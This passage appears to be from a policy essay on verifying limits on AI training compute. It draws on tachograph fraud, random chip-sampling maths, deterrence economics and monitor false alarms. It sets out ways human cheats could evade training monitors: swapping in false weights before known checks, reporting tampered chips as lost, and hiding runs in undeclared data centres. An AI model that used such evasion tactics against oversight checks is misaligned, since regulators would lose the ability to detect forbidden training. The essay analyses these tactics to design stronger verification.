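Undeclared training is harder to reconstruct afterwards than an undeclared truck journey. A truck driver buys fuel, crosses borders and delivers goods to customers who keep their own records. Computation leaves traces such as electricity use, heat and network traffic, but none of them directly shows what the chips computed. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so even a Verifier who recorded it all could learn little from its contents.

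Declared training should be easier to check than a declared journey, provided the Prover keeps good records and both sides trust the computer that repeats the work. A Verifier with those records can repeat part of the calculation and compare the results, whereas nobody can repeat a past journey to check how long it took. The closest equivalent in road transport was the Dutch practice of having a workshop calibrate the same truck twice.

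### One run may be enough

The tachograph system can save lives even if thousands of drivers cheat, because each of them adds only a little to the total risk. A limit on AI training might fail completely if one dangerous model got through, since its owner or a thief could copy it. Missing only 5% of violations would be an excellent result for road enforcement, but might be disastrous for AI. The Verifier does have more time to detect a violation, because a large training run lasts weeks or months, while a driver can hide four hours of driving in an evening. Even so, the higher standard makes AI monitoring harder overall.

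A compute limit is also less stable than a limit on driving hours, because a fixed amount of compute produces a better model each year, while eleven hours at the wheel are as tiring as they were in 1985. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient annually. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that as the cost of reproducing a capability falls, more people have a reason to acquire it. Regulators would have to lower the limit and monitor a growing number of smaller users, or let models as capable as those it was meant to catch fall below it.

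### Chips wear out faster than trucks

Many tachographs stay in use for the life of the truck, about eight years, but Ansari cites an estimate that new chip features could spread widely in about four. Faster replacement makes monitoring easier because better monitors would replace flawed ones sooner across most of the world's compute.

A successful treaty would erode this advantage. Rahman calculates that at today's pace of progress, no training run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, the limit would be about two years. Slower progress would also keep old chips without monitors useful for longer.

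### AI is making software attacks cheaper

Tachograph cheats mostly relied on physical devices, which somebody had to make and fit to one truck at a time. A software flaw in a training monitor could affect every site that used the monitor. Finding such flaws used to take scarce experts, but AI models are getting much better at it.

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is recent evidence of this. A guarded data centre with a simple, isolated monitor would still be harder to attack than an ordinary company network.

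Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws before they install a monitor, but they also have to get the repairs installed everywhere, which can take two years for tachographs. A training monitor with a known flaw would need repair within days, and each urgent update would give the people with access to it another chance to tamper. Easier attacks therefore make AI monitoring harder than the transport record suggests, and are a reason to use monitors with as little software as possible.

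## How much inspection would catch or deter a cheat?

A few hundred random checks will probably catch a cheat who has tampered with 1% of a large fleet of AI chips, if inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. They may need thousands of checks if they usually miss it or if the cheat tampers with fewer chips. Whether the risk deters anyone also depends on what the cheat would gain by tampering and lose if caught.

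### The chance of at least one detection

Suppose a cheat has tampered with a share f of the items that an inspector might check, and the inspector recognises tampering in a share s of the tampered items examined. One random check then exposes the cheat with probability fs and fails with probability 1 − fs. The chance that n checks all fail is (1 − fs)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is:

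1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

This holds only if the inspector chooses at random, each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, and the population is much larger than the sample. For a sample of 300 chips, it gives these results:

| Share of chips with tampering | How often a test recognises it | Chance of at least one detection | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Always | 95% | 300 |
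| 1% | 30% of the time | 59% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | Always | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% of the time | 9% | 10,000 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work as well on a million chips as on 100,000. But 1% of the larger fleet is 10,000 chips, enough to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days, while the 1,000 chips that make up 1% of the smaller fleet would take almost four months. Inspectors therefore need to be able to detect cheating on a smaller share of the chips when the fleet is larger.

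### A driver who cheats on 100 days

The same formula works for trucks if each day of cheating counts as one trial. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. If officers chose those days at random, a driver who cheated on 100 days would have about a 95% chance of being checked on at least one of them. But if officers recognised tampering only one time in ten, they would have about a 26% chance of catching the driver.

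Even 26% is probably too high, because officers check days in blocks. At a roadside stop they can check the last 56 days, or about 40 working days. If every check covered that many days, officers could meet the 3% minimum by stopping each driver once in about 1,300 working days, or roughly every six years. A driver who cheated for 100 working days in a row would have only about a 10% chance of a check that covered any of them. If the officer then had a one-in-ten chance of recognising the method, the overall chance of detection would be about 1%. Seeing 40 false records instead of one would barely improve the officer's chance, because records made with the same magnet look much alike.

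### Sampling the world's chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine to catch a forbidden training run. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments, on average once every ten days, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips every month.

In this scheme, f is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs, or H/(aTC), where H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the run's length in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one fingerprint within 30 days, about 95%, replaces s.

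A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would keep 314 H100s busy for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, f is 0.31%, and inspectors need to examine 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Larger runs need far fewer inspections:

| Size of run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | If the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
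| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

A cheat could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more months to find them. Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit would deal with this by treating all the world's chips as one fleet. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

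The real number of inspectors would probably be much higher, because it must grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips. Ten million chips was more than five times that stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The scheme also promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

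Shavit also expects inspectors to notice when somebody has physically disabled a chip's logging, because most such attacks damage the chip. If inspectors noticed only 30% of the time, the inspections would require about 770 people instead of 232. Johnston's team easily defeated security seals, which is a reason to take that lower detection rate seriously.

### When more checks don't help

In the chip example, a test that works 30% of the time gives a 59% chance of detection only if it fails independently on each chip. But a test may fail because the cheat has found a method that the inspectors don't know, and then it will fail on every chip. If there is a 30% chance that they know the method, 300 tests give them about a 29% chance of catching the cheat, and 10,000 tests only 30%. Dutch truck inspectors found much more manipulation once they had worked out the latest method, which suggests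 that this problem is common. Against this kind of failure, adding a second kind of test would help more than repeating the first thousands of times.

No amount of sampling can find tampering at an undeclared site, since none of its chips are on the list from which inspectors choose.

Cheats may also learn which items inspectors will check. Shavit wants chips to save fingerprints of a model's weights at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. For the same reason, inspectors should wait as long as possible before revealing which chips they will check.

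Even if inspectors choose the sample late, a cheat could claim that the altered chips in it were lost or broken. If 1% of the chips have been altered, a sample of 300 will contain only about three of them. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company facing random inspections might limit its tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. An agreement could count a missing chip as a failed test, but that would penalise some honest owners.

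Baker and colleagues add that a rational cheat will choose whichever kind of violation the Verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose that a Verifier has a 95% chance of finding tampered chips, an 80% chance of exposing a false account of declared training, and a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre. The cheat will build the secret data centre, so the Verifier has about a 10% chance of catching it. Raising the chance of finding tampered chips to 99% would not change that. This reasoning leaves out cheats who combine several small violations, and those who can't afford the safest method.

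### When cheating pays

Cheating is worthwhile when G > pL, where G is the gain, p the chance of detection and L the penalty. This version assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if caught, and that anyone caught bears the penalty.

Suppose a haulier makes €10,000 from 100 days of cheating, after paying for the device. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of about €10,500 would make cheating unprofitable. The penalty would have to be more than €38,000 if the chance were 26%, and more than €1 million if it were 1%.

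Many hauliers could not pay that much. The European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011) reports that in almost every EU country, at least 80% of haulage companies have fewer than ten employees. Once a fine exceeds everything a company owns, raising it further has no effect on the company. The threat of losing a licence can still deter the owner, who would also lose future income.

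Hauliers and drivers may also escape the penalty after being caught. Foreign drivers caught in Britain used to receive a summons to a court hearing some months later, and *Monitoring and Metering* reports that they often didn't appear. A fine of €5,000 that only half of offenders pay has the same expected cost as a fine of €2,500 that everyone pays.

An AI company could pay a much larger fine, but might also gain much more. If a forbidden training run were worth $2 billion and the chance of detection were 59%, the fine would have to exceed about $3.4 billion to deter it. The executives who decided to cheat might not pay any of it themselves, and might have left by the time a court imposed it. Personal penalties would therefore probably deter them better than a larger fine on the company.

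Catching the run before it finishes would deter cheating even more, because the company would also lose the gain. Cheating would then pay only if (1 − p)G > pL, and in the same example a fine of $1.4 billion would be enough to deter it. Shavit suggests that inspectors could look for runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit, though they would need to examine more chips.

Staff may also report a company that cheats. Petrie and Aarne expect this risk to confine a scheme to a small number of trusted employees. But a scheme can sometimes involve a larger group. They point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests.

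No court can reliably collect a fine from a powerful state. Baker and colleagues list other possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, abandoning the agreement in turn, and cyber or military attacks. These would also hurt the countries that used them, so a government might doubt that its rivals would do so. If the chance of detection were 95% but the chance of a serious response only 25%, the government would face about a 24% risk of punishment, and even perfect inspection would raise that only to 25%.

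The gain from cheating is also harder to measure for a state than for a haulier. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept almost any fine or trade sanction, and one that feared its rival was already cheating might see little choice but to cheat too. Inspections can reduce that fear. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

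Petrie and Aarne argue that monitoring only needs to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. That standard is sensible for truck companies but weaker for AI if a single violation could be disastrous. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less attractive without perfect verification. The convention is a poor example because it has no formal inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

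### The cost of false alarms

The detection formula also gives the chance of a false alarm. If a test wrongly reports tampering on 1% of honest chips, a sample of 300 from an entirely honest owner has a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm, so a single alarm would be almost worthless as evidence of tampering. With a test that never makes mistakes, a sample of 300 has the same 95% chance of catching an owner who has tampered with 1% of their chips.

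Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would lower the chance of a false alarm in that sample to about 3%. But across Shavit's 232,000 inspections a year, it would still produce about 23 false alarms, each of which might start a dispute between governments. Inspectors could repeat the test, but this would help only if whatever caused the first error did not also affect the second test.

Ignoring alarms can encourage cheating. When lightning destroyed prepaid electricity meters in South Africa, customers received credit for whatever they said they had not used. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, customers then began poking live wires into their meters to imitate lightning damage. Baker and colleagues specify some of the escalating steps that Cankaya left to negotiators. The Verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a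 temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

Britain's curfew tags show what can happen when a monitor's alarms go to court. Since 1999, some offenders have worn an electronic ankle tag that reports whether they are at home during their curfew. About 20,000 people may be wearing one at any time, so even one error per tag per year would produce about 55 false alarms a day.

*Monitoring and Metering* describes several tag cases in which Anderson was an expert witness. In 2013, a woman convicted of shoplifting was accused of tampering because her tag had indicated that she was out in the evening. The logs contained many false alarms, some due to power cuts and many with no clear explanation. The defence asked for the tag, test equipment, specifications and false-alarm statistics. Serco, the contractor that supplied the tags and brought the prosecutions, promptly dropped the case.

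Other tags, worn by terrorism suspects, tended to break off after about six months. The authorities prosecuted the wearers for tampering and imprisoned them. A secrecy order hid the pattern until a law firm noticed that it was representing three of the men. The government refused to let experts examine its evidence, and courts acquitted all three.

In a later case, Anderson wore a tag himself, as did a materials scientist and a student. Anderson's broke when it caught on a radiator, and the scientist's broke after a game of football. The student's survived several days of Muslim prayer, which the defence suspected of straining the strap, but a few days could not show what would happen over six months. The operator had said that the plastic did not suffer from fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated stress can cause. The government would not name the material, so the experts tested a broken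 piece and found that it was a type of plastic that does suffer from fatigue. The court eventually freed the suspect.

Anderson worked on these cases for the defence, and they are not a representative sample of tag prosecutions. Still, they show that doubt about a monitor can help guilty people as well as innocent ones. If a monitor detects 95% of violations but its evidence convinces a court only a quarter of the time, a cheat faces about a 24% chance of punishment.

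Independent experts would need to test AI monitoring devices and publish their false-alarm rates before anyone relied on the devices in a dispute. An open design like that of Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would make these tests easier, but it would also help cheats look for weaknesses.
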